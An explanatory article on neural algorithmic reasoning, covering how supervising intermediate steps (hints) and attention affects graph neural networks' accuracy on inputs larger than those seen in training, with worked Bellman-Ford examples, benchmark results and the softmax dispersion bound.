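# Supervised attention and generalisation to larger inputs in neural algorithmic reasoning

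## What does it mean to run an algorithm with a neural network?

Neural algorithmic reasoning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train neural networks to carry out classical algorithms, such as those for sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two points. They typically train a network on small inputs, often lists or graphs of no more than 16 items, and then test it on inputs four times or even a hundred times as large. Staying accurate on inputs larger than any seen in training is called size generalisation, and is hard to achieve. Much of the research tests whether it helps to train the network with targets for the algorithm's intermediate steps, or for where the network should direct its attention, as well as for the final answer.

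The algorithms that these networks imitate already work perfectly, but *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) gives a practical reason for imitating them. A route-finding algorithm needs a single number for each road, and reducing live traffic data to that number discards information that the algorithm can't recover. A network that carried out the same steps on long vectors of numbers could take in the raw data directly. Algorithms also provide a clean test of whether a network has learned a rule, because a computer can generate the correct answer for an input of any size.

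Veličković and Blundell use preconditions and postconditions to describe the guarantee that a neural network lacks. If a sorting algorithm receives a finite list of integers (the precondition), it returns the same integers in ascending order (the postcondition), however long the list. Experimenters can show that a neural network succeeds on particular inputs and on some larger ones, but they have no guarantee that it will succeed on all sizes, or even on all inputs of one size.

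### One algorithm on four nodes

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest path from a source node to every other node of a graph. Take four nodes, s, a, b and c, with s as the source, and four edges: s–a of length 1, s–b of length 4, a–b of length 2 and b–c of length 1. The source starts at distance 0 and the others at infinity. At every step each node $i$ looks at its neighbours $j$, adds the length $w_{ji}$ of the connecting edge to each neighbour's current distance, and keeps the smallest result if it improves on its own:

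$$d_i^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(d_i^{(t)},\ \min_{j}\big(d_j^{(t)} + w_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

Each node also records its predecessor, the neighbour that supplied the smallest sum. All nodes update at once, using the values from the end of the previous step. The table shows each distance with the predecessor in brackets.

| After step | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (s) | 4 (s) | ∞ |
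| 2 | 0 | 1 (s) | 3 (a) | 5 (b) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 (s) | 3 (a) | 4 (b) |

In step one, a and b should both read s, while c has nothing useful to read because its only neighbour, b, is still at infinity. In step two, b should switch to a, since 1 + 2 is less than the direct edge of 4. Node c should read b, but b's value at the start of that step is still 4, so c gets 5. In step three, c reads b again and its value falls to 4, because b now holds 3. A fourth step changes no values.

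The proof that this works holds for any number of nodes. After $t$ steps, every node holds the length of the shortest path from the source that uses at most $t$ edges. With positive edge lengths, a shortest path in a graph of $n$ nodes has at most $n - 1$ edges, so $n - 1$ steps are always enough (three here). The rule involves only a node and its neighbours, so it is the same in a graph of four million nodes.

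Training a network offers no such argument. It adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match the training examples, but many different functions can match on small graphs and give different outputs on large ones. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) observes that a small set of inputs and answers may not determine which algorithm produced them. Recording the intermediate steps narrows the possibilities but can still leave more than one. The networks trained in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) reproduced every step on 6,000 small graphs and still failed on deeper ones.

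### Message passing and attention

A graph neural network (GNN) is a natural candidate for the job because its basic operation has the same shape as the Bellman-Ford rule. Each node holds a vector of numbers, $z_i$. A message function $M$ computes a message along every edge, an aggregator $\bigoplus$ combines the messages that arrive at a node, and an update function $U$ merges the result with what the node already had:

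$$h_i = U\Big(z_i,\ \bigoplus_{j} M(z_i, z_j, e_{ji})\Big)$$

Here $e_{ji}$ holds the features of the edge, such as its length. For Bellman-Ford, $M$ would need to add a distance and an edge length, the aggregator would need to pick out the smallest sum, and $U$ would need to compare that sum with the node's own distance. Researchers call this exchange message passing. Training fits $M$ and $U$ once, and every node then uses the same two functions, so a GNN can run on a graph of any size, though this doesn't guarantee that its output is correct.

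The three common aggregators are the sum, the mean and the maximum, each applied separately to every entry of the message vectors. They give different results at node b in step two. If the messages are the negated candidate distances, b receives −4 from s and −3 from a (ignoring c, which is still at infinity). The maximum is −3, the value the algorithm needs, and it would stay −3 if b had a hundred other neighbours offering longer routes. The sum is −7 and grows in size as neighbours are added. The mean is −3.5 and moves towards the values most neighbours send. With the sum or the mean, a larger graph can therefore give the update function values unlike any that occurred in training.

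Attention is a weighted average in which the weights depend on the contents. In the form that Veličković, Buesing and colleagues (2020), in *Pointer Graph Networks*, use, each node $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$ and each candidate $j$ a key vector $k_j$. The dot product of the two is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

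The weights are never negative and sum to one. In an attention-based processor, node $i$ receives the average of its neighbours' vectors, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$.

Suppose that b's scores in step two are again −4 for s and −3 for a. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.27 for s and 0.73 for a, so b reads a blend of the two candidate distances, 3.27, instead of the algorithm's 3. Multiplying the scores by ten raises a's weight to 0.99995, still short of one. Every additional neighbour also takes some of the weight, so the weight spreads over more items as inputs grow, which is known as dispersion. Hard attention avoids the blend by reading only the best-scoring item.

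### The encode-process-decode loop

One round of message passing corresponds to one step of the algorithm, so the network has to run in a loop. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, set out the arrangement that most later work adapts. At step $t$ it computes

$$z_i^{(t)} = f\big(x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad H^{(t)} = P\big(Z^{(t)}, E^{(t)}\big), \qquad y_i^{(t)} = g\big(z_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t)}\big)$$

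The encoder $f$ combines a node's current input $x_i$, which for Bellman-Ford is its distance so far, with the vector $h_i$ from the previous step to produce $z_i$. The processor $P$, a GNN, passes messages among all the $z_i$ along edges with features $E$ and returns a new $h_i$ for every node. From these vectors, the decoder $g$ predicts each node's new distance and predecessor. The predicted distance becomes the input to the next step, which uses the same weights. A small termination network determines when to stop, with a hard limit of one step per node in the graph. The encoder and decoder are single linear layers, so most of the computation happens in the processor. A network of this kind, trained to imitate an algorithm step by step, is called a neural executor.

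A network needs a finite number in place of infinity. The 2019 executor used the length of the longest shortest path in the graph plus one. On the four-node graph that is 5, which is also the distance c should hold after step two, so a 5 is ambiguous. The CLRS benchmark avoids this by recording whether each node is still at infinity as a separate yes-or-no value.

### What the training signal can target

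Step two of the example is enough to separate four kinds of target that a training signal can aim at.

| Training target | What it contains in the example |
|---|---|
| Final answer | The predecessors once the algorithm has finished: s for a, a for b, b for c |
| Intermediate states | The distances after step two: 0, 1, 3 and 5 |
| Pointers or attention weights | In step two, b should put all its weight on a and none on s or c |
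| Masks | In step two, s, a and b are worth reading, and only b and c change |

A loss on the final answer allows the network to compute that answer in any way. A loss on the intermediate states also requires the right distances at every step, but it does not determine how the processor computes them. For example, the processor could compute b's distance of 3 using attention weights that mix several neighbours, as long as later layers correct for the mixture.

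Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, put a target on the weights themselves. Their networks had to count things in a graph, with attention determining how much each node contributed to the count. When the task was to count green nodes, the target weight was $1/N_{green}$ for each green node and zero for the rest. When it was to count triangles, each node's target was proportional to the number of triangles it belonged to. The training loss for a graph of $N$ nodes added a penalty for departing from these targets:

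$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i \alpha_i^{target}\,\log\frac{\alpha_i^{target}}{\alpha_i}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. When the target puts all the weight on one item, as it should for b in step two, the sum reduces to the negative logarithm of the weight the model gives that item. If a has 0.73 of b's attention, the sum is about 0.31. It reaches zero only when a has all of b's attention.

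A mask, by contrast, fixes which items the network can read at each step but leaves open how the network weighs them. *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) uses masks to separate "where" to compute from "what" to compute. Its network sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest number left, and after each step the mask hides that number from later searches. A 0 in the mask means "read this" and a 1 means "ignore it". When the network merges two sorted lists, each with two numbers followed by an end marker, the mask starts as 0 1 1 0 1 1, which exposes only the first number of each list.

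In *Pointer Graph Networks*, all nodes take part in the computation at every step, and the mask determines which nodes' pointers may change. Veličković and colleagues trained the network with one loss comparing the attention weights with the true pointers and another on the masks, so the two kinds of target can be used together.

Supervised attention in a paper may therefore mean a loss on the attention weights or a loss on a mask. A network can also predict a pointer without using it. In the 2019 executor, a separate scoring network predicts each node's predecessor from vectors the processor has already computed. A loss on that prediction trains the network to predict the correct neighbour, but it does not directly constrain which neighbours the processor took information from. In *Pointer Graph Networks*, the predicted pointers become the edges for the next round of messages, so the same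 kind of loss does control where nodes read.

Many studies supervise only the intermediate states and leave attention, if the network has any, unsupervised. *FloydNet* (2026) presents a network that refines its representation of all pairs of nodes together. The paper treats both message passing and supervision of intermediate states as influential but unnecessary design choices.

### Hints and teacher forcing

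The field's name for recorded intermediate states is hints. A training example for Bellman-Ford contains the graph and source as input, the distances and predecessors after each step as hints, and the final predecessors as output. The usual loss adds the two kinds of error, here in the notation of Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{output} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{hint}^{(t)}$$

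The form of each loss term depends on what the network predicts. Squared error suits a distance, and a pointer suits cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct choice. Some implementations average the hint errors over steps instead of summing them, which changes how much weight the hints from a long run have relative to the final answer.

During training, each step can start from either the network's own previous output or the true value. Suppose the network's value for b after step two is 3.27, and the true value is 3. If the network continues from 3.27, c will come out near 4.27. The training program can instead substitute 3, which is called teacher forcing. This keeps early mistakes from accumulating, but no true values are available at test time, so the network has to use its own outputs.

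During training, the original CLRS baselines fed in the true hints with probability 0.5 at each step, a form of teacher forcing. Without it, errors on numerical hints tended to grow without limit along a run and destabilise training. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) dropped teacher forcing so that training would match testing, and stabilised training by other means, including smaller initial weights for numerical hints and a cap on the size of each update.

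Hints also make it possible to check whether a network followed the algorithm, which a correct answer doesn't show. Mylonas and Spyropoulos give the example of sorting, where every correct method produces the same order. In the four-node graph, all the predecessors are final after step two, but c still has the wrong distance, so the output of a network that stopped there would be scored as fully correct.

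### The usual tests

Most of the experiments use one of two benchmarks. The first, CLRS-30, covers thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, known as CLRS after its authors' initials. They include algorithms for sorting, searching, graph problems, string matching and geometry. Every problem is represented as a graph. In sorting, for example, each number is a node, and the sorted order is given by pointers from each number to the one before it. The original benchmark has 1,000 training runs per algorithm on inputs of 16 nodes and tests on inputs of 64. Ibarz and colleagues switched to freshly generated training inputs of mixed sizes up to 16, so that networks could not specialise in one size. Veličković and colleagues left out algorithms whose answers are numbers, because scores would then depend on how a network represents numbers. Shortest-path networks are therefore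 scored on the predecessors they predict, and distances appear only as hints.

The baseline networks in CLRS-30 mostly send messages between all pairs of nodes, whether or not the problem has an edge between them, and the memory this takes limits how large the test inputs can be. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) removed that limit by choosing six algorithms that need messages only along real edges: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's shortest paths, maximum spanning trees, maximal independent sets and eccentricity (the distance from a node to the node farthest from it). Training again uses random graphs of at most 16 nodes, but the test graphs have up to 1,600 nodes and come from three generators.

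Breadth-first search takes roughly one step per edge of distance from the source to the farthest node, so it can need very different numbers of steps on two test graphs with the same number of nodes. In a sample that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi drew from the benchmark's generators, that distance averaged about four edges in 800-node random graphs and about 17 in Delaunay graphs, which join nearby points in a plane.

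Accuracy on these benchmarks can be measured in two ways. Node-level accuracy is the share of nodes with the correct answer, and graph-level accuracy is the share of graphs in which every node is correct. In the four-node example, one wrong predecessor gives a node-level accuracy of 75% and a graph-level accuracy of zero. If each node were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 85% of 16-node graphs would be entirely correct, 53% of 64-node graphs, and roughly three in every 10,000 graphs of 800 nodes. Real errors cluster, so the true figures differ, but Minder and colleagues saw the same pattern in breadth-first search, with near-perfect node-level accuracy on large graphs, almost all of which contained at least one error.

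## Does supervising the intermediate steps help on larger inputs?

In an early and influential 2019 test, Veličković and colleagues trained neural executors on graphs of 20 nodes. Those given targets at every step lost much less accuracy on larger graphs than those trained only on the final answer. In later experiments on the CLRS-30 benchmark, however, adding these intermediate targets, called hints, to the training loss lowered accuracy on some algorithms, and some of the largest gains came from changing how the network uses the hints.

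### Training on 20 nodes, testing on up to 1,500

The training set contained 100 graphs from each of seven families, all with 20 nodes. Ladders, grids and random trees have a regular local structure. The other four families vary more. Erdős–Rényi graphs join every pair of nodes with the same probability, while in Barabási–Albert graphs a few nodes have many edges. Community graphs have four dense clusters with sparse links between them, and caveman graphs have four cliques with some edges removed and a few shortcuts added. For testing, the researchers generated five new graphs per family at each size.

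One network learned Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search at the same time. The breadth-first search only had to compute reachability. It starts by marking the source, and at each step it marks every node that has a marked neighbour. The training loss covered the marks, distances and predecessors after every step, along with the decision to stop. The table shows the percentage of nodes with the correct shortest-path predecessor at the end of the run.

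| How a node combines messages | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.84 | 93.88 | 88.79 |
| Mean | 93.20 | 58.02 | 43.93 |
| Sum | 80.49 | 52.06 | 37.32 |
| Graph attention | 60.37 | 49.71 | 44.90 |

Every network in the table had the same intermediate targets, so those targets were not enough to make a network generalise to larger graphs. The mean network was less than four percentage points behind the maximum network at 20 nodes, but 45 points behind at 100. The maximum network was the most accurate at every size, but its accuracy also fell, to 76.46% at 500 nodes, 72.74% at 1,000 and 67.66% at 1,500, where about one node in three had the wrong predecessor. Training on larger graphs helped, and a maximum network trained on 100-node graphs reached 96.25% on 1,000-node graphs.

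Graph attention scored 60.37% at 20 nodes, so graph size was not its only problem. In the 2019 attention processor, an edge's length affects how much weight a neighbour gets, but it isn't included in the vector passed along the edge. A node therefore has no direct way to add an edge's length to its neighbour's distance, as Bellman-Ford requires. The researchers tried concentrating attention on fewer neighbours, but their best version still trailed the maximum by 44 points at 100 nodes.

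### Removing the intermediate targets

Veličković and colleagues retrained the maximum network without the intermediate targets to measure what those targets contributed. The network had to predict the predecessors directly from the initial input, though it still had a target for when to stop. They also varied how the network learned reachability.

| Training of the maximum network | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
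|---|---|---|---|
| Distances and reachability together | 96.84 | 93.88 | 88.79 |
| Reachability first, then shortest paths | 95.54 | 88.74 | 83.16 |
| Distances without reachability | 78.29 | 77.53 | 81.06 |
| No intermediate states | 95.56 | 85.87 | 78.84 |

The network trained with both kinds of intermediate target scored 1.28 percentage points higher than the one trained with neither on 20-node graphs, a difference of about nine nodes out of roughly 700. On 100-node graphs, the difference was almost ten points. Testing only on graphs of the training size would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

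The run without reachability casts doubt on the paper's claim that the distance targets clearly help. With distance targets alone, the network scored 17 points lower at 20 nodes than the network with no intermediate targets, and only two points higher at 100. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread across training runs, so the two-point difference could be due to chance. Most of the ten-point gain appeared only when the network also learned reachability.

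The paper's explanation for this transfer comes from information theory. Let $X$ be the input and $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ the outputs of two algorithms that share a subroutine. If the outputs have information in common beyond what the input provides, then

$$H(Y_A \mid X) > H(Y_A \mid Y_B, X)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Knowing the output of the second algorithm makes the first one's output less uncertain. Taken literally, this can't apply to a deterministic algorithm, because the input already fixes the output and both entropies are zero.

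The extra algorithm may have helped by completing the description of Bellman-Ford's state. When both searches start from the same source, a node's reachability mark is 1 after $t$ steps exactly when its Bellman-Ford distance is finite. The mark therefore separates real distances from the placeholder that the 2019 executor used for infinity.

The gap was much larger on Prim's algorithm, which finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the nodes at the lowest total length. It starts from one node and repeatedly adds the shortest edge that leads to a new node. With targets at every step, the maximum network predicted 93.23% of predecessors correctly at 20 nodes and 90.02% at 100. The accuracy of the network that learned only from the final tree fell from 71.02% to 23.61%.

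The supervised network didn't reproduce the order in which Prim's algorithm adds nodes. It chose the correct next node 87.85% of the time at 20 nodes, but only 41.37% of the time at 100. The predecessors it predicted could still be right because a graph whose edges all have different lengths has only one minimum spanning tree, so adding the correct edges in another order gives the same tree.

The 66-point gap on Prim's algorithm overstates the effect of the training targets on size generalisation. The network without them was already 22 points behind at 20 nodes, so it had not learned the task well even at the training size. It also no longer added nodes one at a time. Similarly, in the shortest-path experiment, a network that doesn't predict distances can't feed them into its next step. Both experiments therefore measure the value of running the algorithm step by step with the intermediate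 results available, not just the value of the extra loss terms.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of training graph. A maximum network trained only on Erdős–Rényi graphs found 93.94% of predecessors on 100-node graphs of the same family but 63.26% on trees. One trained only on trees reached 97.33% on trees but 64.04% on community graphs. Training on all seven families avoided such low scores, but on community graphs it gave 79.65%, compared with 86.38% from training on Erdős–Rényi graphs alone.

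These differences fit the structure of the graphs. A tree has one path between any two nodes, so finding the shortest paths only requires working outwards from the source. A grid has many routes to compare, and a mistake near the source can affect every node beyond it. In a community graph, a node has about 3 neighbours inside its cluster when the graph has 20 nodes, and about 17 when it has 100.

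### Why learning one step might carry over

A single step of Bellman-Ford is much simpler than the whole shortest-path problem. A node's final predecessor can depend on edges anywhere in the graph, while its next distance depends only on its neighbours. A loss at every step trains the network to learn this local rule, and each training graph provides an example of it for every node at every step.

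Keyulu Xu and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of algorithmic alignment. According to Ibarz and colleagues, its main result is that a network provably needs fewer training examples when its components match the operations of the target algorithm. The maximum network matches Bellman-Ford closely because its aggregator already performs the algorithm's only nonlinear operation, choosing the best candidate. The network only has to learn a linear function, which can hold for distances longer than any in training.

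Under the theory, an aligned network needs fewer examples to do well on inputs like those in training, but it isn't guaranteed to do well on larger ones. It can still learn a wrong rule that fits the small training graphs.

A wrong rule can go unnoticed when it depends on the number of neighbours. In the 2019 Erdős–Rényi graphs, nodes have about four neighbours on average at 20 nodes and about seven at 100. If a network that sums its messages learns to divide the total by four, its values at a node with seven neighbours will be 1.75 times too large after one step. Because the error compounds, they will be about 270 times too large after ten steps. In the experiments, the sum network's mean squared error on distances rose from 0.156 at 20 nodes to 4.745 at 50, and was infinite at 100.

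Averaging can instead make a signal too weak when a node has many neighbours. In breadth-first search, one marked neighbour should be enough to mark a node. That neighbour supplies a third of the average if there are three neighbours, but only about 6% if there are 17, which may be too little for a network that learned on small graphs. The mean network's final reachability accuracy fell from 100% at 20 nodes to 21.40% at 100 nodes. Veličković and colleagues attribute this to the mean network devoting most of its capacity to shortest paths, since all the aggregators can learn breadth-first search when it is the only task.

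The maximum neither grows nor fades in this way, but size still affects it. The more neighbours a node has, the more likely it is that one of them sends a message that is too high, and the maximum will select it.

A 2026 experiment by Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi isolates the effect of summing more cleanly. They trained a breadth-first-search network that averaged its neighbours' hidden vectors, and all 23 training runs were perfect on deep, dense test graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. When they changed only the averages to sums, just eight runs were perfect. Both versions also took a maximum over the neighbours' reachability marks, so the result is evidence against sums but doesn't show that averages alone are enough.

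Reusing one rule for more steps on a larger graph also lets small errors accumulate. The maximum network's mean squared error on distances rose nearly 50-fold, from 0.005 at 20 nodes to 0.238 at 100, though it was still far lower than any other network's.

Veličković and colleagues also checked which neighbours the maximum network relied on. For a given node, they looked for the smallest set of edges that still let the trained network predict reachability correctly, and took the most important edge as the one it had used. On 20-node graphs, that edge led to the true breadth-first predecessor 93.85% of the time. Supervising the intermediate results was thus enough to make the network rely mostly on the right neighbours, at least at the training size, although the loss did not specify which neighbour reachability information should come from.

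### Hints across thirty algorithms

CLRS-30 made it possible to test hints on many more algorithms. The first networks tested on it were all trained with hints, and the best of them averaged a micro-F1 score of only 52.31% on inputs of 64 items. For pointers, micro-F1 is the percentage that are correct. In 2022, Ibarz and colleagues raised the average to 75.98% with Triplet-GMPNN, which became the usual baseline for later work.

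They made two main changes to the processor. A gate, closed at the start of training, lets a node keep its old vector when the algorithm doesn't change it. Triplet messages let the network compute values for pairs of nodes, which algorithms such as Floyd-Warshall need. Floyd-Warshall finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes by trying each other node $k$ as a midpoint:

$$d_{ij} = \min_k (d_{ik} + d_{kj})$$

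The processor follows the same pattern, computing a vector for every triplet $i$, $j$, $k$ and taking the maximum over $k$. The score on Floyd-Warshall rose from 28.76% for the best earlier network to 48.52%.

Other changes dealt with problems that the hints had caused. In eleven algorithms, one hint recorded an order of the nodes that never changed during a run. Predicting this order was trivial, but a network could come to depend on the particular values that occur in small inputs, so Ibarz and colleagues supplied the order as an input instead. When they undid their improvements one by one in a network that had learned all thirty algorithms together, bringing back teacher forcing reduced performance the most.

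The network that learned all thirty algorithms with a single processor matched the separate networks on average, which extends the 2019 finding that algorithms can be learned together. The rise from 52% to 76% shows that better architecture and training can make hint-based networks generalise better, but because all these comparisons used hints, we can't tell from them how much the hints contributed.

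### Inputs that share the same next step

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, compared training with and without hints. They also proposed a new way to use hints, called Hint-ReLIC, based on the observation that many different inputs lead an algorithm to take the same next step. For example, bubble sort begins by comparing the first two numbers in a list, so it starts by swapping 2 and 1 on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3]. On [2, 5, 1, 3], however, it starts by comparing 2 with 5 and leaves them in place.

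Hint-ReLIC takes a training input and enlarges it without changing the next step. In depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, suppose that node 4 is about to receive node 2 as its parent. The method can add nodes and edges that the search would not visit before that point. It then trains the network to represent the correct choice, 4 and its parent 2, in the same way in both graphs, and differently from other possible parents. For a graph $x$, its enlarged version $x'$, the correct pair $i$ and the alternatives $j$, the main part of the loss has the form

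$$-\log\frac{\exp\phi\big(f(x,i),\,f(x',i)\big)}{\sum_{j \neq i}\exp\phi\big(f(x,i),\,f(x',j)\big)}$$

where $f$ is the network's representation and $\phi$ measures how similar two representations are. This replaces the usual loss on the next hint. The enlarged inputs have at most one node more than the largest training input, so the network still doesn't see anything close to the test size.

The table compares three ways of training on inputs of up to 16 items, with scores measured on inputs of 64 items. The conventional version is a retrained Triplet-GMPNN. The first row averages the published scores over all 17 algorithms in the study.

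| | Conventional hints | No hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 algorithms | 78.9 | 83.2 | 93.0 |
| Heapsort | 32.12 | 68.50 | 95.16 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.53 | 57.63 | 76.79 |
| Binary search | 74.60 | 93.21 | 89.68 |
| Articulation points | 88.93 | 81.97 | 98.45 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 46.51 | 40.80 | 72.23 |

Conventional hints did worse than no hints on 12 of the 17 algorithms. Many of the differences are small, and each score averages only a few training runs, but the drops in score on heapsort, binary search and strongly connected components are large. This nearly reverses the 2019 result. One likely reason is that the newer networks receive the original input again at every step, so they depend less on hints to keep track of the problem. Bevilacqua and colleagues note that hints made networks follow the algorithm's steps more closely but had less effect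 on the final answer.

Hints have also given mixed results in other work. They improved *FloydNet* on six of the CLRS algorithms but not on most of the rest. A network may also fail to learn its hints properly, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos found for the standard insertion-sort baseline.

Hint-ReLIC beat training without hints on 15 of the 17 algorithms, all except binary search and breadth-first search. It also added a reversed copy of every pointer hint, so that each node has a record of which nodes point to it. Adding these reversed pointers to the conventional network raised its average by only about 1.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the new loss and the enlarged inputs, which train the network to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the current step. This is stronger supervision than a list of intermediate states, because someone has to know the algorithm well enough to decide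 what can safely be added.

### Removing the memory between steps

Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, changed what the network could carry from one step to the next. In CLRS-30, the hints at each step contain the algorithm's whole state, so they are enough to determine the next step, which is called the Markov property. But a standard executor also keeps a hidden vector for every node from the previous step. The loss on the hints doesn't constrain everything in that vector, so the vector can hold patterns that happen to work on small inputs.

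The simplest version of their network, ForgetNet, drops the hidden vector and starts each step from only the input and the predicted hints. It beat an otherwise identical network on 23 of the 30 algorithms and raised the average score from about 73% to 79%. The score rose from 30.33% to 97.12% on depth-first search and from 70.62% to 95.19% on insertion sort. It fell on some other algorithms, including Floyd-Warshall (from 53.00% to 38.14%).

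Bohde and colleagues trace these losses to the early part of training, when the predicted hints are still poor. Without a hidden vector, each step has to start from the previous step's mistakes. Their second version, G-ForgetNet, therefore keeps the vector $h_i$ but multiplies it by a learned gate $g_i$ with values between 0 and 1:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \big[\bar{x}_i^{(t)},\ g_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t-1)}\big]$$

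Here $\bar{x}_i$ encodes the input and current hints, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A penalty on the size of $g_i$ pushes the gate to close as training goes on. On Floyd-Warshall, the signal passing through the gate fell almost to zero.

G-ForgetNet beat the standard network on all 30 algorithms and averaged 82.89%. But on depth-first search it scored 74.31%, 23 points below the version with no hidden vector, so the gate doesn't always provide the full benefit of removing the hidden vector.

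These results suggest why hints can matter more in some networks than in others. A network that keeps hidden vectors can use them to carry forward information that isn't in its hints. ForgetNet has to pass all its intermediate results through the hints, so the training loss covers everything it carries forward. This approach works only if the hints are complete. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) describes choosing hints as difficult, because they need to hold enough information to guide the network without making the task needlessly complex.

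In Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's breadth-first-search experiments, a network similar to ForgetNet was perfect on deep, dense graphs in all 23 training runs, while the standard version was perfect in 17. A network that kept its hidden vectors but limited each training update to a single step was also perfect in all 23. Removing the memory is therefore not the only way to prevent the standard version's failures.

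The next table gives scores for the three main hint-based networks on the same tasks, again with 64 items. The depth-first-search score for Hint-ReLIC comes from *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), and every other score comes from the paper that introduced the network.

| Algorithm | Triplet-GMPNN | Hint-ReLIC | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.73 | 99.00 | 99.96 |
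| Depth-first search | 47.79 | 100 | 74.31 |
| Bellman-Ford | 97.39 | 95.54 | 99.18 |
| Dijkstra | 96.05 | 97.74 | 99.14 |
| Prim | 86.39 | 87.97 | 95.19 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 48.52 | 72.23 | 56.32 |
| Insertion sort | 78.14 | 92.70 | 98.40 |
| Heapsort | 31.04 | 95.16 | 57.47 |

Of the two newer methods, G-ForgetNet does better on Prim's algorithm and insertion sort, while Hint-ReLIC does much better on heapsort and depth-first search. The methods are compatible, and Bohde and colleagues expected combining them to improve results further.

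### Hint-based results from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent CLRS-30 averages among these hint-based networks come from Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*. Most executors encode each hint with a single linear layer. Their method, ReNAR, uses a small GNN instead and also trains the network to reconstruct the current hints from their encoded form. This raised the average of a retrained Triplet-GMPNN from 83.63% to 87.11%. On graph algorithms, the average rose from 86.68% to 93.75%, with depth-first search rising from around 60% to nearly 100%.

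Another version hides some of the hints and trains the network to fill them in from the rest. In depth-first search, for example, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time must still be in progress. This version averaged 88.41%, but that figure uses the best result from five proportions of hidden hints, which inflates the average. The retrained baseline also scores well above the 75.98% that Ibarz and colleagues published, and the paper describes its score as an average over the hints at every step. Comparisons within the paper are therefore the safest.

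Most of the improvement seems to come from the new encoder rather than the extra training target, at least on graph algorithms. When Huang and colleagues kept the linear encoder and added only the reconstruction loss for that target, accuracy hardly improved. Results on graph algorithms stayed stable when they kept the new encoder and varied the weight of the reconstruction loss, even to zero.

*KNARsack* (2025) applies step-by-step supervision to the knapsack problem, which is not in CLRS-30. The aim is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The classical algorithm fills in a table of the best value for each possible limit, then works backwards through it to find which items to take. The network follows the same two phases, with targets for the intermediate states. The paper reports that this design, which combines the supervision with an architecture that has to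 use the table, generalises better to larger inputs.

Supervising every step can also worsen generalisation if the target is wrong. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a network to decide whether one node of a graph can be reached from another. One version had a loss only after the last step, and the other had a loss on its answer after every step. After one step, the second version was right about 65–70% of the time on paths 12 edges long, even though one step can carry information along only one edge. It had probably learned to guess from clues such as how densely connected the graph was, and it failed on deeper paths even when given many more steps.

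A breadth-first-search hint trains the network to predict only what the algorithm could have computed by that step. After one step, the target is the set of nodes within one edge of the source, which the network can compute exactly. A loss on the final answer after one step instead trains the network to predict something it can't yet compute, so the network can lower the loss by guessing well.

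## Why does attention blur as inputs grow?

As inputs grow, softmax attention spreads over more items. This is called dispersion, and it may not be visible at all at the training size. Yan and colleagues saw it in networks they trained to sort, and Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that it must occur under fairly general conditions.

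### A ceiling on every attention weight

Softmax often includes a temperature $T$, which divides each score $s_i$ before the exponential:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_j/T)}$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ widens the gaps between scores and concentrates the weight on the highest ones. Ordinary softmax has $T = 1$, and it approaches hard attention as $T$ goes to zero.

Suppose that all $n$ scores lie between $m$ and $M$. The top of the fraction is then at most $\exp(M/T)$. Each of the $n$ terms in the bottom is at least $\exp(m/T)$, so the bottom is at least $n\exp(m/T)$. Dividing one by the other gives

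$$\alpha_i \le \frac{1}{n}\exp\left(\frac{M-m}{T}\right)$$

Swapping $m$ and $M$ gives a lower bound of the same form, so every weight, even that of the best item, falls in proportion to $1/n$.

This dispersion lemma assumes that $m$ and $M$ stay fixed as $n$ grows, that the temperature stays fixed above zero, and that the softmax covers all $n$ items. It therefore doesn't apply to hard attention or to attention with a mask that hides most of the items. In a graph neural network that attends only along real edges, $n$ is the number of neighbours, so attention need not disperse on a large graph if every node has few neighbours. Most of the CLRS-30 baselines connect every pair of nodes, which makes $n$ the size of the whole graph.

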